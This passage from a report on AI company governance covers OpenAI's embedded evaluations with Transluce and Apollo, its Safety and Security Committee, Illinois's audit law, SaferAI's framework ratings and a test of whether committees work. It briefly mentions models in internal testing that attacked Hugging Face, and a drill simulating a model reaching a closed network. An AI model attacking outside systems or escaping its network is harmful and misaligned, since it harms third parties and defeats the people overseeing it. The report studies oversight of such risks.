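Transluce's agreement with OpenAI gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a useful role. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and the SSC and, if necessary, to the committee directly. The SSC will also receive the unredacted report, which gives its members evidence that OpenAI's managers haven't summarized for them. Members could learn more by asking Transluce, without executives present, which requests OpenAI had refused.

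The public will see less of Transluce's findings than the committee will. OpenAI can read Transluce's report in advance and ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this rule, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing, so the rule could hide problems at the stage where the worst known incident began. OpenAI could let Transluce publish those results after six months or when the model is released, whichever comes first.

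Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This protects OpenAI from gossip and may produce stronger evidence, because a formal statement is harder to retract than a casual remark. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true but embarrassing remark out of the report by declining to confirm it.

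Both groups can tell the public how such restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research also says OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work essential.

Apollo used that right within three weeks. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would work in two stages, so the two sides may disagree partly about what belongs in the first one. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the agreement, but they know before the report comes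 out that its conclusions may be narrower than its title suggests.

In its principles for outside assessors, published in September, OpenAI also calls for time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers work this way too, but the delay needs a fixed limit, or a company could postpone a bad report by never finishing the repair.

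The assessors have different financial ties to OpenAI. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, but only to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Goodfire is less clearly independent. Mowshowitz relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might later sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That would be a good way to improve OpenAI's models, but a director shouldn't count it as an independent check.

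Even an unpaid assessor needs OpenAI's permission to do another assessment. Transluce hopes to return in 2027 with broader access, and a harsh first report might make that less likely. OpenAI could remove this pressure to be lenient by letting the SSC choose the assessors and decide whether to renew their work.

Assessors also need the company to act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The terms Transluce lists don't require OpenAI to respond to Transluce's report. OpenAI could promise to answer each finding in writing within 30 days and send the committee a copy.

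### Audits that the law requires

A company can end a voluntary program whenever it wants, but in Illinois some audits will be legally required. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

A legal duty has a clear advantage over OpenAI's pilots because a company can't cancel the audit after a bad year. New York removed a similar requirement from its RAISE Act before the law took effect, so Illinois will be the main American test of whether such audits are practical.

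How much the audits reveal will depend on the standard auditors use. If they mostly check whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. Suppose one company promises that its committee will review every frontier model at least ten days before release, and another promises "appropriate oversight". An auditor could fail the first company for missing its deadline by a day, but could fail the second only if it did something outrageous. Auditors should therefore also report which promises were too vague to check.

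There may not be enough qualified auditors by 2028. Accounting firms know how to sample records and interview managers, but few can judge a test of a model's hacking skills. The organizations that can are small, and some already work for the companies they would audit.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

Several groups publish ratings of AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organization SaferAI, is the most detailed rating of safety frameworks. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasons and the relevant quotations for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disputes a score can point to the exact sentence it disagrees with.

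Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54% overall, which the researchers call the peer ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risk | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% | 31 |
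| Analyzing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is by far the largest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analyzing AI risk don't exist yet. The size of the gap is encouraging, because it means the typical company could improve its governance a lot by copying what its competitors already promise.

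The scores for independent oversight were especially low. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also 0%. Anthropic got 75% on that criterion, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Many frameworks also left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, which doesn't commit them to taking it.

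There are reasons for some caution about these numbers. The benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their rules, so a score of 18% is less bad than it sounds. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, also helped develop the risk management framework used as the benchmark, so other experts might have chosen different criteria. Several companies have changed their frameworks since the study, including Anthropic, whose current policy dates from 2026.

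Companies may also have a legal reason to avoid the specific promises that SaferAI awards points for, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks, with 33 indicators in six areas according to Stelling and colleagues. The institute also surveys companies, and OpenAI described the outside testing of o3 in its response. Surveys can reveal practices that a framework doesn't mention, but the companies answering them want good grades.

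*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy group's scorecard, grades OpenAI on its promises to the attorneys general. It concludes that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". Its main evidence is that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The scorecard comes from critics, but that figure is easy to check.

### Why a good score can mislead

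Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documents may not reflect what it does, and that their scores depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. Both are serious problems for anyone judging a committee.

A rating based on documents can put a company far ahead of another whose safety committee does more in practice. In a hypothetical case, the higher-rated company has a 40-page framework with a safety committee, a veto, an internal auditor and a chief risk officer, but the committee receives each file the night before launch and has never objected to anything. The lower-rated company has a three-page policy that hardly mentions its committee, but last year the committee held back two models until engineers fixed their safeguards.

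Errors like this can make a company's governance look stronger or weaker than it is. OpenAI and Microsoft would have earned points for their old joint Deployment Safety Board, although Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without the board's review. OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't mention that the SSC can halt a release, so anyone who graded only that document would underestimate the committee's authority. The zeros for internal audit have a similar weakness, because a framework gets no credit for auditors it doesn't mention. Microsoft and Meta both appeared to have internal audit teams when Schuett looked in 2023.

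Ratings of frameworks are still useful for finding out what a company has promised, but judging whether its governance bodies work requires evidence of what they have done.

### A short test of practice

Five questions would tell an investor, regulator or new director a lot about a governance body:

- Has it used its powers? A body that has never delayed or refused anything in two years may simply work with very careful product teams. Its members should still be able to describe the closest case.
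- Has it changed decisions? The best evidence is a comparison of the company's plan before the review with what the company did afterwards. A two-week delay in which nobody fixed anything shouldn't count.
- Does it have its own staff and budget? What matters is how many people work only for the body, and whether it can hire an outside expert without asking management.
- How long does bad news take to reach it? The clock should start when the first employee notices an incident, because starting it when executives find out would hide the delay below them.
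- Does it publish its reasons? A summary that leaves out secrets is enough, provided that readers can tell what the body objected to and what the company did about it.

The SSC is a good body to test this check on because it has real power and outsiders have studied it closely. The table uses information that was public by autumn 2026.

| Question | What the public knows | What the public can't tell | Result |
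|---|---|---|---|
| Powers used | Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified to two formal requests for delay | Which models, and for how long | Yes |
| Decisions changed | Kolter said its questions also delayed other models | Whether any safeguards changed as a result | Partly |
| Staff and budget | The company must give the Foundation reasonable resources | Whether anyone works only for the committee, and how much it can spend | Unknown |
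| Time from incident to report | The committee was overseeing the Hugging Face review by July 24 | When it first heard about any of the earlier warnings | Unknown |
| Reasons published | No published explanation of the two delays | Whether the committee recorded its reasons privately | No |

The SSC clearly passes on one of the five questions. It could still be a good committee, because two of the answers are unknown and could turn out to be excellent. But outsiders who trust it are relying mostly on its legal powers and a few sentences of testimony from its chair.

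OpenAI could easily use its annual public report to fill some of these gaps. Its agreements with the attorneys general require the report, which covers progress toward its mission, and the first was due about a year after the October 2025 restructuring. The coalition Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain when the SSC used its authority and whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also asks how directors who sit on both boards handle their conflicting loyalties, and whether the non-profit has its own lawyers.

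Some of this information is sensitive, and a company might reasonably refuse to describe a flaw it hasn't fixed. But OpenAI could publish the number of delays, their total length in days, the number of people who work only for the committee, its budget, and the typical time between an incident and the first notice to a member. None of these figures would help a hacker or a competitor much.

A company could manipulate the figures it publishes about its governance bodies. A committee could request several one-day delays to look active, and managers could classify embarrassing incidents as minor to make the average reporting time look short. Internal auditors should therefore check the figures before the company publishes them. They could choose five recent releases and use emails and meeting records to work out when the committee received each file, what it asked for and what changed.

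Auditors could also run a drill. With the agreement of the committee's chair, they would plant a realistic but harmless warning, such as a fake alert that a model had reached a closed network, and time how long it took to reach the committee. If it arrived in six hours, the directors in the opening example could have some confidence that a year without notices was a year without incidents. If it never arrived, they would find out that warnings were not reaching the committee without a real attack having to reveal it.
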